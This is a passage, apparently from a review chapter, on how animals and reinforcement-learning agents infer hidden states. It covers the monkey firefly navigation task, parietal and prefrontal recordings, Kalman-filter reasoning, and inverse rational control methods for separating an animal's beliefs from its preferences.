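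Silencing the region's activity in trained mice, however, largely abolished the influence of past rewards on the next choice, and that influence mostly returned on later trials. So learning the task seems to require changes in the orbitofrontal cortex's connections, while performing it seems to depend mainly on ongoing activity there. The experiment does not show what drives those changes, and other forms of synaptic change may have continued during the blocking.

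Leaving can be the better choice even right after a reward. In *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026) had four rats look for rewards in three patches, each with two ports. Staying in a patch lowered the chance of reward there, and leaving restored it. The rats gradually learned to visit a poorer patch briefly and then return to the best one, even when the poorer patch had just given them a reward.

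Activity in their medial prefrontal cortex changed over the same period. Early in learning, rewards and failures pushed the activity in nearly opposite directions. Later, both moved it towards the pattern that preceded leaving. The activity also shifted back as the rat travelled to a new patch, before the rat found out whether there was a reward, which is consistent with the rats inferring that the new patch had refilled.

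### Optimal beliefs and past choices

The evidence so far suggests that mice infer hidden states, but not that they do it optimally. *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making* (Findling, Hubert and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 139 mice by the International Brain Laboratory, a large collaboration of neuroscience groups. A striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre for water. The probability that it would appear on the right switched without notice between 0.2 and 0.8, in blocks of 20 to 100 trials. On some trials the pattern had no contrast, so the mouse could not see it and had to rely on what it had learned about the current block.

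The mice got 58.7% of these invisible trials right, which is better than chance. An observer that chose left or right with the probabilities given by the optimal belief would have got 61.1% right. After a switch, the mice also took about twice as long as this observer to recover.

A simpler rule, which Findling and colleagues call the action kernel, explained most of the mice's behaviour better than the optimal belief did. Under this rule, the mouse keeps a running average of its choices, weighted towards recent ones, and expects the pattern on the side it has chosen more often. The influence of a choice faded over about five trials, close to the best rate for this rule. At its best, the rule performs only 1.9% below the optimal belief. It works because most patterns are visible and the mice usually respond to them correctly, so their choices are a good record of where the patterns have been.

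The rule goes wrong after mistakes. If a mouse turns the wheel for "right" and gets no water, it could work out that the pattern was on the left. The optimal belief would then shift to the left, but the action kernel shifts to the right, because the mouse chose right. The mice did worse on invisible trials after a mistake than after a correct choice, as the action kernel predicts. As in the two-step task, they made poor use of the information in a missing reward.

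Findling and colleagues then looked for the expectation in the brain by trying to decode the optimal belief from activity just before each pattern appeared. They succeeded in 73 of 242 regions, about 30%. With their statistical threshold, chance alone would produce about 12. When they added imaging data and applied a stricter threshold, 58 regions remained, including early visual areas and regions involved in decisions and movement. Posture and eye movements could not fully explain the results.

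Although the researchers trained the decoder to estimate the optimal belief, the decoded signal differed from it. Choices simulated from the signal were less accurate after the mouse's mistakes, which would not happen with the optimal belief. The signal also depended on the last five or six choices, and decoding worked better when the target was the action kernel, a running average of past choices. The optimal belief and the action kernel are similar enough for a decoder trained on one to pick up the other.

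## Monkeys steering to a vanished target: beliefs about position in parietal cortex

In most of the tasks described so far, the animal's actions did not change the hidden state. A moving animal changes it constantly, because every step alters its position relative to things it can't see. Dora Angelaki, Xaq Pitkow and their co-workers study this problem with a virtual-reality game called the "firefly task".

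### The firefly task

A monkey faces a screen showing a wide, flat ground. A disc flashes on the ground for 0.3 seconds, between 1 and 4 metres ahead and up to 40 degrees to either side, and then disappears. The monkey steers towards it with a joystick that controls forward speed (up to 2 metres per second) and turning speed (up to 90 degrees per second). If it stops within about 0.6 metres of the disc's centre, it gets a drop of juice.

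Small triangles cover the ground, but each one jumps to a new place after only a quarter of a second, so the monkey can't use them as landmarks. As the monkey moves, the triangles stream past. This visual motion, called optic flow, shows how fast the monkey is moving and turning but not where it is.

Zhang, Pitkow and Angelaki (2024), in *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation*, set the task out as a POMDP with steps of 0.1 seconds:

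- the hidden state is the monkey's position, heading and speeds, together with the position of the target;
- the observations are noisy readings of forward and turning speed, plus the target's position during the first 0.3 seconds;
- the actions are the two joystick settings;
- the reward comes only at the end of the trial, if the monkey has stopped close enough to the target.

The monkey can work out where it is by adding up its movements:

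new position = old position + speed × 0.1 seconds, in the direction of the current heading

The heading changes with turning speed in the same way. This process is called path integration. Every misjudged speed adds an error to the estimated position, and without landmarks nothing later in the trial corrects it.

### Signs that monkeys keep track of the target

Two changes to the task suggest that the monkeys relied on path integration rather than planning all their joystick movements when they saw the disc and then carrying them out blindly. When the experimenters made the joystick more sensitive, the monkeys adjusted from the first trial, whereas a fixed plan would have carried them far past the target. They also compensated when an unexpected push moved them off course.

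Their eyes provide a more continuous measure. In *Tracking the Mind's Eye*, Lakshminarasimhan, Avila and colleagues (2020) recorded the gaze of three monkeys and five people during the task. As someone approaches a spot on the ground, the spot moves lower in their view and closer to the middle. The researchers calculated where the eyes would point if they stayed on the invisible target, and compared this with where the eyes actually pointed. Their tracking index is the square root of the share of variation in eye position that the calculation explains, so 1 means perfect tracking.

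In the half-second after the target vanished, the index averaged 0.73 in monkeys and 0.71 in people. By the last half-second of steering, it had dropped to 0.35 in monkeys and 0.18 in people, both still above chance. The experimenters had never rewarded the monkeys for looking at the target.

The eyes also follow moving scenes by reflex. To check for this, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues replayed the monkeys' own trials to them as a film, without the joystick. The tracking index averaged 0.27 during steering and 0.08 during the replay. The monkeys may not always have looked at the disc when it appeared in the film, but the index was still only 0.07 after correcting for the starting position of their eyes. One monkey showed little difference between steering and watching, perhaps because it was imagining steering during the film.

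If gaze follows the monkey's estimate of the target's position rather than the true position, errors in gaze should correlate with errors in steering. The tracking error and the stopping error did correlate, but only weakly, at 0.14, compared with 0.04 when the researchers shuffled trials with similar target distances.

They tested whether eye movements help, but only in the five people. On half the trials, the participants had to keep looking at a cross fixed on the screen. Their accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.77, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The correlation between the target's distance and the distance they travelled fell from 0.71 to 0.49. Eye movements seem to help, but it isn't clear from this test how. Following the target may store the estimate in the position of the eyes, leaving less to remember, or it may make optic flow easier to interpret. Staring at a cross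 may also be distracting in itself.

### Recordings from area 7a

Four of the researchers behind the eye-movement study later recorded from area 7a, part of the posterior parietal cortex, and published the results in 2023. Area 7a receives information about visual motion and sends signals to the hippocampal formation, which is involved in navigation. The researchers recorded 1,612 units in 32 sessions with three monkeys. To avoid counting the same neuron twice, they based their main analysis on 244 neurons from each monkey's best session.

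The monkeys earned juice on 61.5% of trials and stopped 41 centimetres from the target on average. To measure accuracy, the researchers calculated how many trials would have succeeded with each possible size of reward zone, then compared this with the same calculation after shuffling the targets between trials. Accuracy by this measure was 0.88 when the target vanished and 0.94 on the 10% of trials when it stayed visible. The monkeys' errors therefore came partly from losing track of the target and partly from imprecise steering.

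The researchers then fitted a statistical model to each neuron's activity to separate the influences of speed, hand movement, eye position and the unseen target. About 37% of neurons were tuned to the target's distance or angle, meaning their firing varied with one or both even after the model accounted for the other influences. About 52% were tuned to forward or turning speed and 58% to hand movement. Many responded to a mixture of these.

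Most of the neurons tuned to distance preferred short distances. The researchers suggest this may be because places near the target have the highest value. If so, part of what looks like an estimate of position could instead be an expectation of juice, which grows as the target gets closer.

### Errors on single trials

The most informative test used a decoder, a weighted sum of the activity of all the neurons recorded together. The researchers trained it to estimate the true distance to the target, then examined its errors. A monkey might stop half a metre short of the target because it thinks it has arrived. If the neurons encode the monkey's estimate, the decoder should also underestimate the distance.

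The decoder's errors did tend to match the monkey's. It typically underestimated the distance by 13 centimetres on trials where the monkey stopped short, and overestimated it by 11 centimetres on trials where the monkey went too far. The decoder's error alone distinguished these two kinds of trial 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

This suggests that the activity reflected where the monkey believed the target was, not where it really was. However, monkeys slow down before they stop. The decoder used every neuron, including the many that responded to speed and hand movement, so it may have learned to associate slowing down with being near the target. It would then underestimate the distance whenever a monkey stopped short, even if no neuron tracked the target. This is less likely to be the whole explanation, because individual neurons were tuned to distance in an analysis that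 accounted for speed and hand movement.

The decoder's errors about speed also correlated with its errors about the target's position (0.15 for distance and 0.26 for angle). Path integration would produce such correlations, since misjudging speed leads to misjudging position. They don't show that area 7a does the integrating, because it could receive both signals from elsewhere.

### Changing the rules of the world

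In further sessions with two of the monkeys, the researchers changed one part of the task at a time. They thinned the triangles to a 25th of their usual density, made the joystick up to twice as sensitive, or pushed the monkey off course for a second. The monkeys' accuracy fell only from 0.88 to 0.84.

The neurons' tuning to speed and hand movement also remained fairly stable. Their tuning to the target's position changed more, as did their coupling, the extent to which a spike in one neuron made a spike in another more or less likely shortly afterwards. The table shows how stable each was, from 0 (completely different) to 1 (unchanged).

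| Change to the task | Stability of coupling | Stability of tuning to target position |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer triangles | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| More sensitive joystick | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Unexpected push | 0.36 | 0.53 |

Thinning the triangles makes the observations less reliable, but the monkey still moves through the world as before. The other two changes, which break the usual link between what the monkey does and where it ends up, had larger effects. The researchers therefore propose that the connections within area 7a contain the monkey's internal model of how its position changes.

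Their measure of coupling is statistical and does not show physical connections. They mixed normal and altered trials within a session, so it is unlikely that the connections themselves were changing back and forth. The researchers acknowledge that signals from elsewhere in the brain could have changed how the neurons influenced each other.

They supported their proposal by training a recurrent network of 100 units to steer to remembered targets. The training signal was the distance between where the network was and where it should have been, so this was not reinforcement learning. Although the researchers never trained the network to output its position, its units became tuned to the target's distance and angle. As in the monkeys, the decoding errors correlated with the stopping errors, though more strongly (0.55, compared with 0.29).

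The network needed extra training to handle the pushes and the more sensitive joystick, whereas the monkeys adapted at once. This training changed only the connections between units and left the input and output connections fixed. As in the monkeys, the network's tuning to speed and movement stayed stable while its tuning to position changed. But keeping the input and output connections fixed largely guaranteed the stable tuning.

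### Three areas compared

Area 7a may not be the main place where the brain keeps track of the target. In *Coding of latent variables in sensory, parietal, and frontal cortices*, Noel, Balzani and colleagues recorded from area 7a and two other areas in three monkeys, across 82 sessions of the same task. The other areas were the dorsal medial superior temporal area (MSTd), which processes optic flow and which neuroscientists usually class as sensory, and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which is linked to working memory.

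| Area | Neurons | Most characteristic tuning | Preferred distance to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSTd | 231 | Eye position | Mostly 2 to 4 m |
| Area 7a | 3,200 | Speed, acceleration, starting and stopping | About half within 0.3 m |
| Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | 823 | Distance and angle, from the start and to the target | Mostly 2 to 4 m |

Neurons tuned to hidden quantities were most common in the prefrontal cortex, where between 31% and 58% of neurons responded to each quantity. Surprisingly, tuning to the unseen target was more common in MSTd than in area 7a, though area 7a had more neurons tuned to how far the monkey had travelled and turned since the start. Noel and colleagues suggest that area 7a may contribute mainly to path integration, while MSTd and the prefrontal cortex keep track of the goal.

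Statistical coupling was also more common between neurons in MSTd and the prefrontal cortex than between either area and area 7a. About 12% of prefrontal neurons were coupled to activity in MSTd, while no more than 4% of neurons in either area were coupled to activity in 7a. This is odd because anatomical studies have found that MSTd and the prefrontal cortex both connect to area 7a but not directly to each other.

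The coupling from MSTd to the prefrontal cortex seems to have more to do with gaze than with steering. In sessions with more coupling, the monkeys followed the invisible target better with their eyes (r² = 0.63), but they did not earn more rewards or steer with less bias. Because the monkeys look towards where they think the target is, signals about gaze and the goal are hard to separate, even with a model that includes both. Noel and colleagues point out that their results are correlations, and that a third area could be driving both MSTd and the prefrontal cortex.

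### Agents with separate or shared modules

These recordings come from monkeys that had mastered the task, so they can't show how an animal might learn to track its position from reward. Zhang and colleagues studied this question in artificial agents trained by reinforcement learning.

Each agent had two networks. The "actor" chose the joystick settings, and the "critic" estimated their value, Q, the discounted reward expected after a given action in the current situation. The critic learned from reward prediction errors, with a discount factor of 0.97 for each 0.1-second step. The actor learned to choose actions with high estimated values. Neither network ever received the agent's true position, so any memory of it had to develop because it helped predict or earn reward, as in the Value RNN of Hennig and colleagues.

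The researchers compared two ways of building each network. In the "holistic" version, a single recurrent layer of 220 units did everything. The "modular" version had a recurrent module of 128 units followed by a memoryless module with two layers of 300 units. Only the recurrent module could keep track of position, because doing so required adding up movements over time. In the modular critic, only the second module received the action being evaluated, so the first module could not calculate the action's value. The two versions had about the same number of adjustable connections.

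All four combinations of actor and critic learned the basic task, but agents with a modular critic learned faster and took shorter, straighter paths. Their paths differed from one monkey's about as much as two monkeys' paths differed from each other. But the agents were much more accurate than the monkeys, and the fully modular agent succeeded on nearly every trial.

Zhang and colleagues then froze all the connections and tested the agents with a joystick 1.5 or 2 times as sensitive, and with pushes of up to 2 metres per second. Agents with a modular critic made smaller errors in both tests. With the more sensitive joystick, the fully modular agent did best, with errors similar to the monkeys'. The agents that steered worse also had less accurate estimates of their position, which the researchers decoded from the actors' recurrent units.

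The tests were not entirely new to the agents, though. The researchers had saved many versions of each agent during training, and for each test they used the version that earned rewards fastest under similar conditions. Because they did this for every architecture, the comparison between agents is fair, but this selection makes the agents' likeness to monkeys less impressive.

### Why the modular agents coped better

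An agent has two sources of information about its speed: the command it has just sent to the joystick and the optic flow that follows. A Kalman filter combines them like this:

estimated speed = predicted speed + K × (observed speed − predicted speed)

K = σₐ² ÷ (σₐ² + σₒ²)

Here σₐ is the typical error of a prediction based on the command, and σₒ is the typical error of an observation. After an early phase of training without observation noise, σₐ was 40 centimetres per second and σₒ was 20, so the best value of K was 1,600 ÷ 2,000 = 0.8, which means a good tracker should rely mostly on its observations.

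If the joystick becomes twice as sensitive, the agent pushes it fully forward expecting to move at 200 centimetres per second, but moves at 400. With K = 0.8 and no noise, it estimates its speed as 200 + 0.8 × 200 = 360. By the time it thinks it has travelled 3 metres, it has gone 3.3, which is still within the reward zone. With K = 0.2, it estimates only 240 and goes 5 metres before it stops.

Zhang and colleagues couldn't read K directly from a trained network, so they increased each kind of noise and compared the agent's loss of accuracy with that of reference agents that had a built-in Kalman filter. The modular agent behaved like a filter that relied mainly on observations, as it should have. Agents with a holistic critic behaved more like a filter that relied on its own commands. Ten times as much training corrected this in the holistic agent, but it still did worse on the altered tasks.

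Relying on observations helped because both tests made the agent's predictions wrong but left its observations reliable. When the researchers instead made the observations much noisier, the holistic agent did better than the modular one, so the advantage of the modular design depends on the task.

Having more modules was not enough either. In a larger comparison of 15 agents, a critic with the same two modules did no better than a single recurrent layer if both modules received the action. The advantage came from restricting the information each module could use. *Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning* (2026) also reports an advantage for separate modules, in a task where an agent with incomplete observations has to navigate around a predator.

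The design that worked best kept the tracking of position apart from the calculation of value, but it is unclear whether brains do the same. The recordings from monkeys show signals about position, speed and gaze mixed together in all three areas. Brains could still have a separate system for value, since none of these recordings came from the basal ganglia, where it sits in many of the models in earlier sections.

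### An estimate or a belief?

Zhang and colleagues call the agents' internal estimate of position a belief, and the studies of monkeys use the word in much the same way. In a POMDP, however, a belief also represents how uncertain the agent is. Two monkeys that both estimate the target is 1 metre ahead would have different beliefs if one were sure to within 10 centimetres and the other only to within 50.

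The decoders in these studies produce a single position, so they can't show whether the neurons also represent uncertainty. The decline in eye tracking during a trial can't show this either, though Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues interpret it as a sign of growing uncertainty in the subjects' beliefs. A brain that kept only a best estimate would also accumulate errors, and the subject's gaze would drift from the target in the same way.

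The modular agent also doesn't need to represent uncertainty to weight its two sources sensibly. In many tracking problems, K has to change from moment to moment as the tracker's uncertainty about its position changes. In this task, K depends only on the two noise levels, which stayed the same after the first phase of training, so a network can learn it as a fixed number. The reference filters that the modular agent resembled also kept K fixed when the noise increased.

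In the simulated task, an agent could do very well with a best estimate and a fixed safety margin, so it has little reason to do more. With the noise used in training, an ideal tracker that travelled 4 metres straight ahead at full speed would estimate its position with a standard deviation of about 8 centimetres along its path and less than 15 to the side. The reward zone had a radius of 65 centimetres. In the tiger problem, by contrast, an agent that acts on its best guess after one sound loses heavily.

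Uncertainty should matter more to monkeys, which miss by 41 centimetres on average. They also tend to stop short of distant targets. Noel and colleagues describe this as the best strategy for an animal whose uncertainty grows faster than the distance it travels. But the artificial agents stopped short too, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this to discounting, since an agent that stops at the near edge of the reward zone gets its reward sooner. A monkey that wanted its juice quickly would also stop short, even if it had only a best estimate and didn't track its uncertainty. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to infer from the monkey's steering what it assumes about noise and delay, including any mistaken assumptions.

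A more direct experiment would change the monkey's uncertainty without changing its estimate. After stopping, the monkey could choose between a small, certain drop of juice and a large drop that it would get only if it was close enough to the target. The experimenter would thin out or remove the triangles for part of some journeys. A monkey that represented its uncertainty should choose the certain drop more often after travelling further without good optic flow, even if it stopped no further from the target. The experimenter could then look for neural activity that predicted this choice among trials with the same decoded position. Thinning the triangles might not be enough, because in the eye-movement study it lowered the tracking index only from 0.31 to 0.28, which was not a statistically significant difference.

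## Inverse rational control: recovering an internal model from actions

A monkey that keeps stopping short of its target in the firefly task earns less juice than it could. Pitkow, Schrater and their co-workers suggest that it may still be acting optimally given its beliefs about the world. For instance, it may misjudge how fast it moves but choose the actions that would be best if its estimate were correct. If so, its mistakes are evidence about its assumptions, which an experimenter can try to infer from its actions. The researchers call this method inverse rational control.

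### Rational but not optimal

An optimal agent earns as much reward as possible, on average, in the real task. Kwon and colleagues call an agent rational if its actions would earn the most according to its own internal model and preferences. In *Extracting rational thoughts from behaviour* (Cashin-Garbutt, 2021), Pitkow says rational means "optimal but for the wrong model". The definition includes preferences because the experimenter counts only drops of juice, while the monkey may also dislike the effort of pushing the joystick.

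A better-known method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers only an agent's rewards from its actions. It assumes that the agent knows how the world works, so any odd action has to come from an odd preference. Inverse optimal control, as Kwon and colleagues use the term, takes the rewards as known and infers the agent's model of how the world changes. (Other researchers use the term for methods that infer preferences.) Inverse rational control is meant to infer both the rewards and the model at once, for an agent that can't see the full state.

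Inferring an agent's preferences from its actions can give the wrong answer if the method ignores the agent's beliefs. Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty*, using a simulated agent that had to reach a target in a room. The agent sensed its own position less accurately the further it was from a light, so it first went to the light, away from the target, to find out where it was. From 100 such journeys, a standard method that ignores beliefs identified the right target but wrongly inferred that the agent preferred one side of the room. Straub and colleagues' method, which tracks what the agent could have believed, correctly attributed the detour to the agent's poor senses and found almost no preference for the light.

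### From actions to parameters

Kwon and colleagues distinguish two sets of parameters. The true parameters, φ, determine how the world the experimenter built behaves, such as how far a push on the joystick moves the monkey. The agent's parameters, θ, determine what it believes and does. They describe what the agent assumes about that world, how noisy its senses are, and what it likes and dislikes. The experimenter knows φ and records every state and action, but never sees the agent's sensations or beliefs.

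To work out what an agent with a given θ would believe, Kwon and colleagues use the extended Kalman filter. It represents the belief as a bell curve, with a mean for the best estimate and a variance for the uncertainty. The mean changes as in the filter from the previous section, except that the weight K is no longer fixed and depends on how uncertain the agent is at that moment. For a single quantity that the agent can observe, each step works out K and the variance like this:

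- predicted variance = old variance + σₐ²
- K = predicted variance ÷ (predicted variance + σₒ²)
- new variance = (1 − K) × predicted variance

Here σₐ and σₒ are the typical errors that the agent expects in its predictions and its observations. Without observations, K is zero and the variance adds up over steps. If each step adds an independent error of 5 centimetres, an agent that has taken 16 steps should be unsure of its position by 5 × √16 = 20 centimetres.

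The ordinary filter is exact only if each new state is a weighted sum of the old state, the action and some noise. Steering doesn't meet this condition, because where a step forward leads depends on the heading. At every step, the extended filter replaces the curved relationship with the straight line that matches it at the current estimate. Kwon and colleagues compared this filter with particle filters, which represent a belief by many guesses, and found the approximation reasonable for the firefly task.

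The agent also needs a policy, and the best policy is different for every θ. Training a new agent for each θ in the search would take far too long, so Kwon and colleagues train one actor and one critic, as in the steering agents of the previous section, and give both networks θ as an extra input alongside the belief. Each training episode uses a new, randomly drawn θ for both the agent and the simulated world, so for every θ the networks learn to act well in the world the agent believes in. After training, the experimenter can get a different agent's policy by changing the θ input.

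What remains is to find the θ that makes the recorded actions most probable. The search starts from a guess. Given that guess and the recorded journeys, it draws 50 sequences of sensations that the agent might have had, and the filter turns each sequence into beliefs. It then adjusts θ to raise the following total, draws new sensations, and repeats:

Σₗ Σₜ [ ln O(oₜ⁽ˡ⁾ | sₜ; θ) + ln π(aₜ | bₜ⁽ˡ⁾; θ) ]

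The sums run over the samples l and the time steps t. The term with O is the log probability of the sampled sensation, given the true state, if the agent's senses are as noisy as θ implies. It keeps the estimate of sensory noise consistent with the samples. The term with π is the log probability that an agent with this θ, holding the sampled belief, would take the action that the real agent took. This term provides most of the information about costs and mistaken assumptions. The full formula also includes a term for how the world moved, but that term depends only on φ, so it doesn't affect the search.

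The π term has to allow for some variation in the agent's choices. A perfectly rational agent always takes the best action, so every other action would have a probability of zero, and a single slip would rule out the correct θ. *Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018), an earlier version of the method for tasks with only a few possible actions, lets the agent sometimes choose a worse action. The worse the action is, the less likely the agent is to choose it.

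### Tests on simulated agents

Kwon and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents with known θ in the firefly task. With 500 journeys of about 5 to 15 steps each, the estimates closely matched the true values. This is a realistic amount of data, since animals in such experiments complete hundreds of trials. The error shrank roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of journeys.

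The method can be this precise because small differences in probability add up over many steps. The 500 journeys contain about 5,000 steps. If one θ makes each action 1% more probable than another θ does, their total log-probabilities differ by 5,000 × ln 1.01, or about 50, so the first θ makes the whole record more than 10²¹ times as probable. For the same reason, even if no member of the family resembles the animal, one of them will still fit the record overwhelmingly better than the rest. The simulated agents couldn't reveal this problem, because they came from the same family that the search covered.

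### Looking for the inferred beliefs in a network

Fitting θ also gives the belief the agent should have held at each moment. In *Rational thoughts in neural codes*, Wu, Kwon and colleagues (2020) call these beliefs "rational thoughts" and propose looking for them in neural activity. They first tried this on an artificial neural network, where they could record every unit.

The network performed a foraging task that the 2018 paper describes in detail. Food appears and disappears at random in two boxes, and the colour of each box gives an ambiguous clue about whether it contains food. The agent can wait, walk between the boxes, rest halfway, or press a button to open the box it is at. Walking and pressing have costs. Opening a box removes any food, so the agent's belief that the box contains food drops to zero and then recovers. If we ignore the colours, the belief b changes at each step to

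b′ = (1 − ε) × b + γ × (1 − b)

where γ is the chance that food appears in an empty box and ε the chance that it disappears from a full one.

For one box in the 2018 simulations, the true values were γ = 0.15 and ε = 0.05, but the agent assumed 0.20 and 0.10. Two steps after emptying the box, it would put the probability that food was back at 0.34, when the true probability was 0.27. Each press had a cost of 0.3, and food was worth 1. If the agent stood at the box and considered only the next press, it would therefore press after two steps, when it should wait three. After a long absence, it would instead underestimate the probability of food, because its belief levels off at 0.67 and the true probability at 0.75. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow recovered both the agent's mistaken assumptions and its costs from the colours it saw and the actions it took.

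In the 2020 study, Wu, Kwon and colleagues used the network in place of the animal. They fitted a rational agent to its behaviour, then examined whether the network's activity contained the inferred beliefs (encoding), whether the encoded beliefs changed from one step to the next as the fitted model predicted (recoding), and how they led to actions (decoding). They report recovering the network's internal model, its preferences, and the rule by which the beliefs encoded in its activity changed. Pitkow told Medical Xpress (2020) that if the modelled thoughts and the brain's representations of them change in parallel, researchers can be more confident that they have captured part of the computation.

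This test is stricter than simple decoding, which succeeded even in the random networks of Hennig and colleagues. It also uses the right target, the fitted belief. If food returns too quickly in a network's internal model, the network's activity should follow the mistaken belief of 0.34, whereas a decoder trained on the true probabilities would have a target of 0.27. Testing changes in the decoded belief is most useful when it differs from the fitted belief, because if the two matched perfectly at every step, their changes would match as well. If the decoded belief is briefly too high and the network computes with that signal, the next decoded belief should also be too high, by the amount the update rule predicts.

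### A mistaken belief or a dislike of travelling

An agent with the correct rates would also press after two steps, as the forager does, if each press subtracted only 0.25 from its reward. The monkey's stopping short is ambiguous in the same way. Suppose the target is 3 metres ahead, the reward zone begins 0.6 metres before it, and the monkey stops after 2.4 metres. It may overestimate its speed by 25% and think it has reached the target. Or it may know exactly where it is but dislike travelling, and so stop at the edge of the zone.

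More trials with the target at 3 metres cannot settle this, but trials under other conditions can. The table gives the distance, in metres, at which each kind of monkey would stop. It has two columns for overestimated speed because a monkey could either misread the optic flow or rely on the joystick alone and misjudge the effect of a push.

| Condition | Misreads optic flow | Misjudges the joystick | Dislikes travelling |
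|---|---|---|---|
| Target at 3 m | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Target at 2 m | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Target at 4 m | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Target at 3 m, joystick 1.5 times as sensitive | 2.4 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Target at 3 m and still visible | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.4 |

Trials with a visible target best distinguish a monkey that misjudges its speed from one that dislikes travelling. The first no longer has to rely on its estimate of speed and goes all the way, while the second still stops at the edge. The recordings from area 7a already include such trials. Varying the distance is less efficient, because the two predictions differ by only 20 centimetres and the monkeys missed the target by 41 centimetres on average.

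Experimenters have made some of the other changes too. *Sensory Evidence Accumulation Using Optic Flow in a Naturalistic Navigation Task* varied the joystick's sensitivity for macaques and people. *Context-invariant beliefs are supported by dynamic reconfiguration of single unit functional connectivity* cut the density of the optic flow 50-fold, so macaques had to rely much more on what they had learned about the joystick. Any mistake in a monkey's model of the joystick should then have a larger effect on where the monkey stops.

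Real monkeys are also unsure of their position, which makes the patterns in the table harder to tell apart. A monkey that dislikes travelling shouldn't aim exactly for the edge of the zone, because it would often miss. How far inside it should aim depends on its uncertainty, which grows with distance, so its stops could resemble those of a monkey that misjudges its speed. Offering more juice would help distinguish the two, because it should draw the monkey that dislikes travelling further into the zone but wouldn't correct a misjudged speed.

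In some tasks, beliefs and preferences are impossible to separate however much data there is. Healy, Berniker and Ahmed (2023), in *Learning vs. minding*, give a simple example in which a person has to keep some quantity x at zero. Left alone, x changes at a rate of a times its size, and the person's control changes it by b times the effort u. The person has learned only a proportion ε of the true a, and weighs errors against effort in the ratio q/r. The best control for such a person is u = −Kx, where

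K = (εa + √(ε²a² + b² × q/r)) ÷ b

If a and b are both 1, someone who has learned the task completely (ε = 1) and has a ratio of 3 gets K = 1 + √4 = 3. Someone who has learned only half of it (ε = 0.5) but has a ratio of 6 gets K = 0.5 + √6.25 = 3, so the two people will move identically from any starting point.

Healy and colleagues then used a more detailed model to reanalyse an experiment in which people reached for a target while a robot pushed their hand sideways. Older adults still made larger errors than younger ones at the end of practice, and researchers had taken this to mean that they learned less. In the fitted models, the younger adults could have learned from 65% to 90% of the robot's force and the older adults from 60% to 85%. Both groups may have learned equally well, and the older adults may have been less willing to put effort into reducing their errors.

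Experimenters can separate beliefs from preferences by changing something that affects the two differently. Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors*, simulated people whose responses depended on both a prior expectation about the target and a dislike of effort. With 90 trials at one level of sensory uncertainty, the estimates of the two were imprecise and traded off against each other. With 45 trials at each of two levels, both estimates were fairly precise. The second level helps because a prior expectation affects responses more when sensory information is poor, while the dislike of effort stays the same. The design relies on the person's prior expectation and dislike of effort not changing between the two conditions, which is plausible if the trials are mixed together.

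### Can any behaviour be made to look rational?

Without limits on the model, inverse rational control can explain any behavior as rational, because a theorist can always suppose that the animal finds it rewarding to do exactly what it did. Critics have made a similar objection to Friston's active inference.

In the interview with Cashin-Garbutt, Pitkow says that researchers cannot assume animals are rational, and that behaviour counts as irrational only as long as nobody has found a reason for it. Under that definition, the general hypothesis that animals are rational can't be refuted, but a particular family of models can. Such a family has a fixed structure and a limited number of parameters, and once fitted it has to predict the animal's behaviour in conditions not used for fitting.

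The recovered model should also predict behaviour better than simpler rules do. In the International Brain Laboratory's study, for example, mice mostly expected the pattern on the side they had recently chosen, and this rule described their behaviour better than the optimal belief did. In Cashin-Garbutt's interview, Pitkow responds to the possibility that the brain is just a "big bag of tricks" by saying that one could still ask why it has these tricks and how it picks one. Those are good questions, but they don't show that a model of a rational agent with mistaken assumptions would predict behaviour better than a bag of tricks.

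One NeurIPS reviewer wanted a test of this kind, and was surprised that Kwon and colleagues had not compared their model's predictions on new data with those of an existing, simpler Bayesian model of the firefly task. Kwon and colleagues replied that their method should easily recover the older model, so this would be more of a sanity check. The reviewer accepted the point but, like the others, still considered the paper borderline without results from real subjects.

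The answer may also depend on which family the researcher chose. In an earlier version of their paper, Kwon and colleagues concede that a good fit doesn't show that the animal belongs to the family, and they recommend widening the family where necessary. But they also describe inferring rewards and dynamics together as "in general, an ill-posed problem", which becomes solvable only when the model is constrained enough. A wider family lets the animal be wrong about more assumptions, and each of these adds another possible explanation for the same actions.

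*Principles of frugal inference and control* (2024) shows how much the choice can matter. In its version of the POMDP, the agent is penalized for reducing its uncertainty as well as for acting. Such an agent may have vague beliefs despite good senses, because sharper beliefs aren't worth the effort. A method that left out this penalty could wrongly infer that the agent's senses were poor. Some economists face the same problem, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one of their methods, which estimates preferences and the penalty for acquiring information together.

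The problem also appears in human data. Straub and colleagues fitted seven different cost functions to experiments in which people threw bean bags, slid a virtual puck or produced a set force. For one person in the force task, the inferred prior expectations varied greatly with the assumed cost function. For one person in the puck task, the data weren't enough to determine which cost function was best.

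Neural recordings can partly test the assumed family of models, because the models are fitted only to behaviour. If the family is badly wrong, the inferred beliefs should be harder to find in the brain than those from a better family. This test won't distinguish models whose beliefs are nearly the same, like the two that the International Brain Laboratory compared in its mice.

### Applications to animals and people

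In August 2021, Pitkow told Cashin-Garbutt that work with worms, mice, monkeys and humans was under way. The first results from monkeys came the next year in a conference abstract, *Rationalizing How Monkeys Catch Fireflies* (Chen, 2022), which describes the method's first use on experimental data. The fitted model captured how the monkeys steered. The results suggested that monkeys change how much weight they give to their senses when the controls behave unexpectedly, and that they value targets straight ahead more than targets to the side.

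A monkey that apparently prefers straight-ahead targets might like the juice just as much at side targets but expect to lose its way when turning. Because the model includes uncertainty, it could in principle distinguish this from a real preference, but the abstract gives no figures for how well it did.

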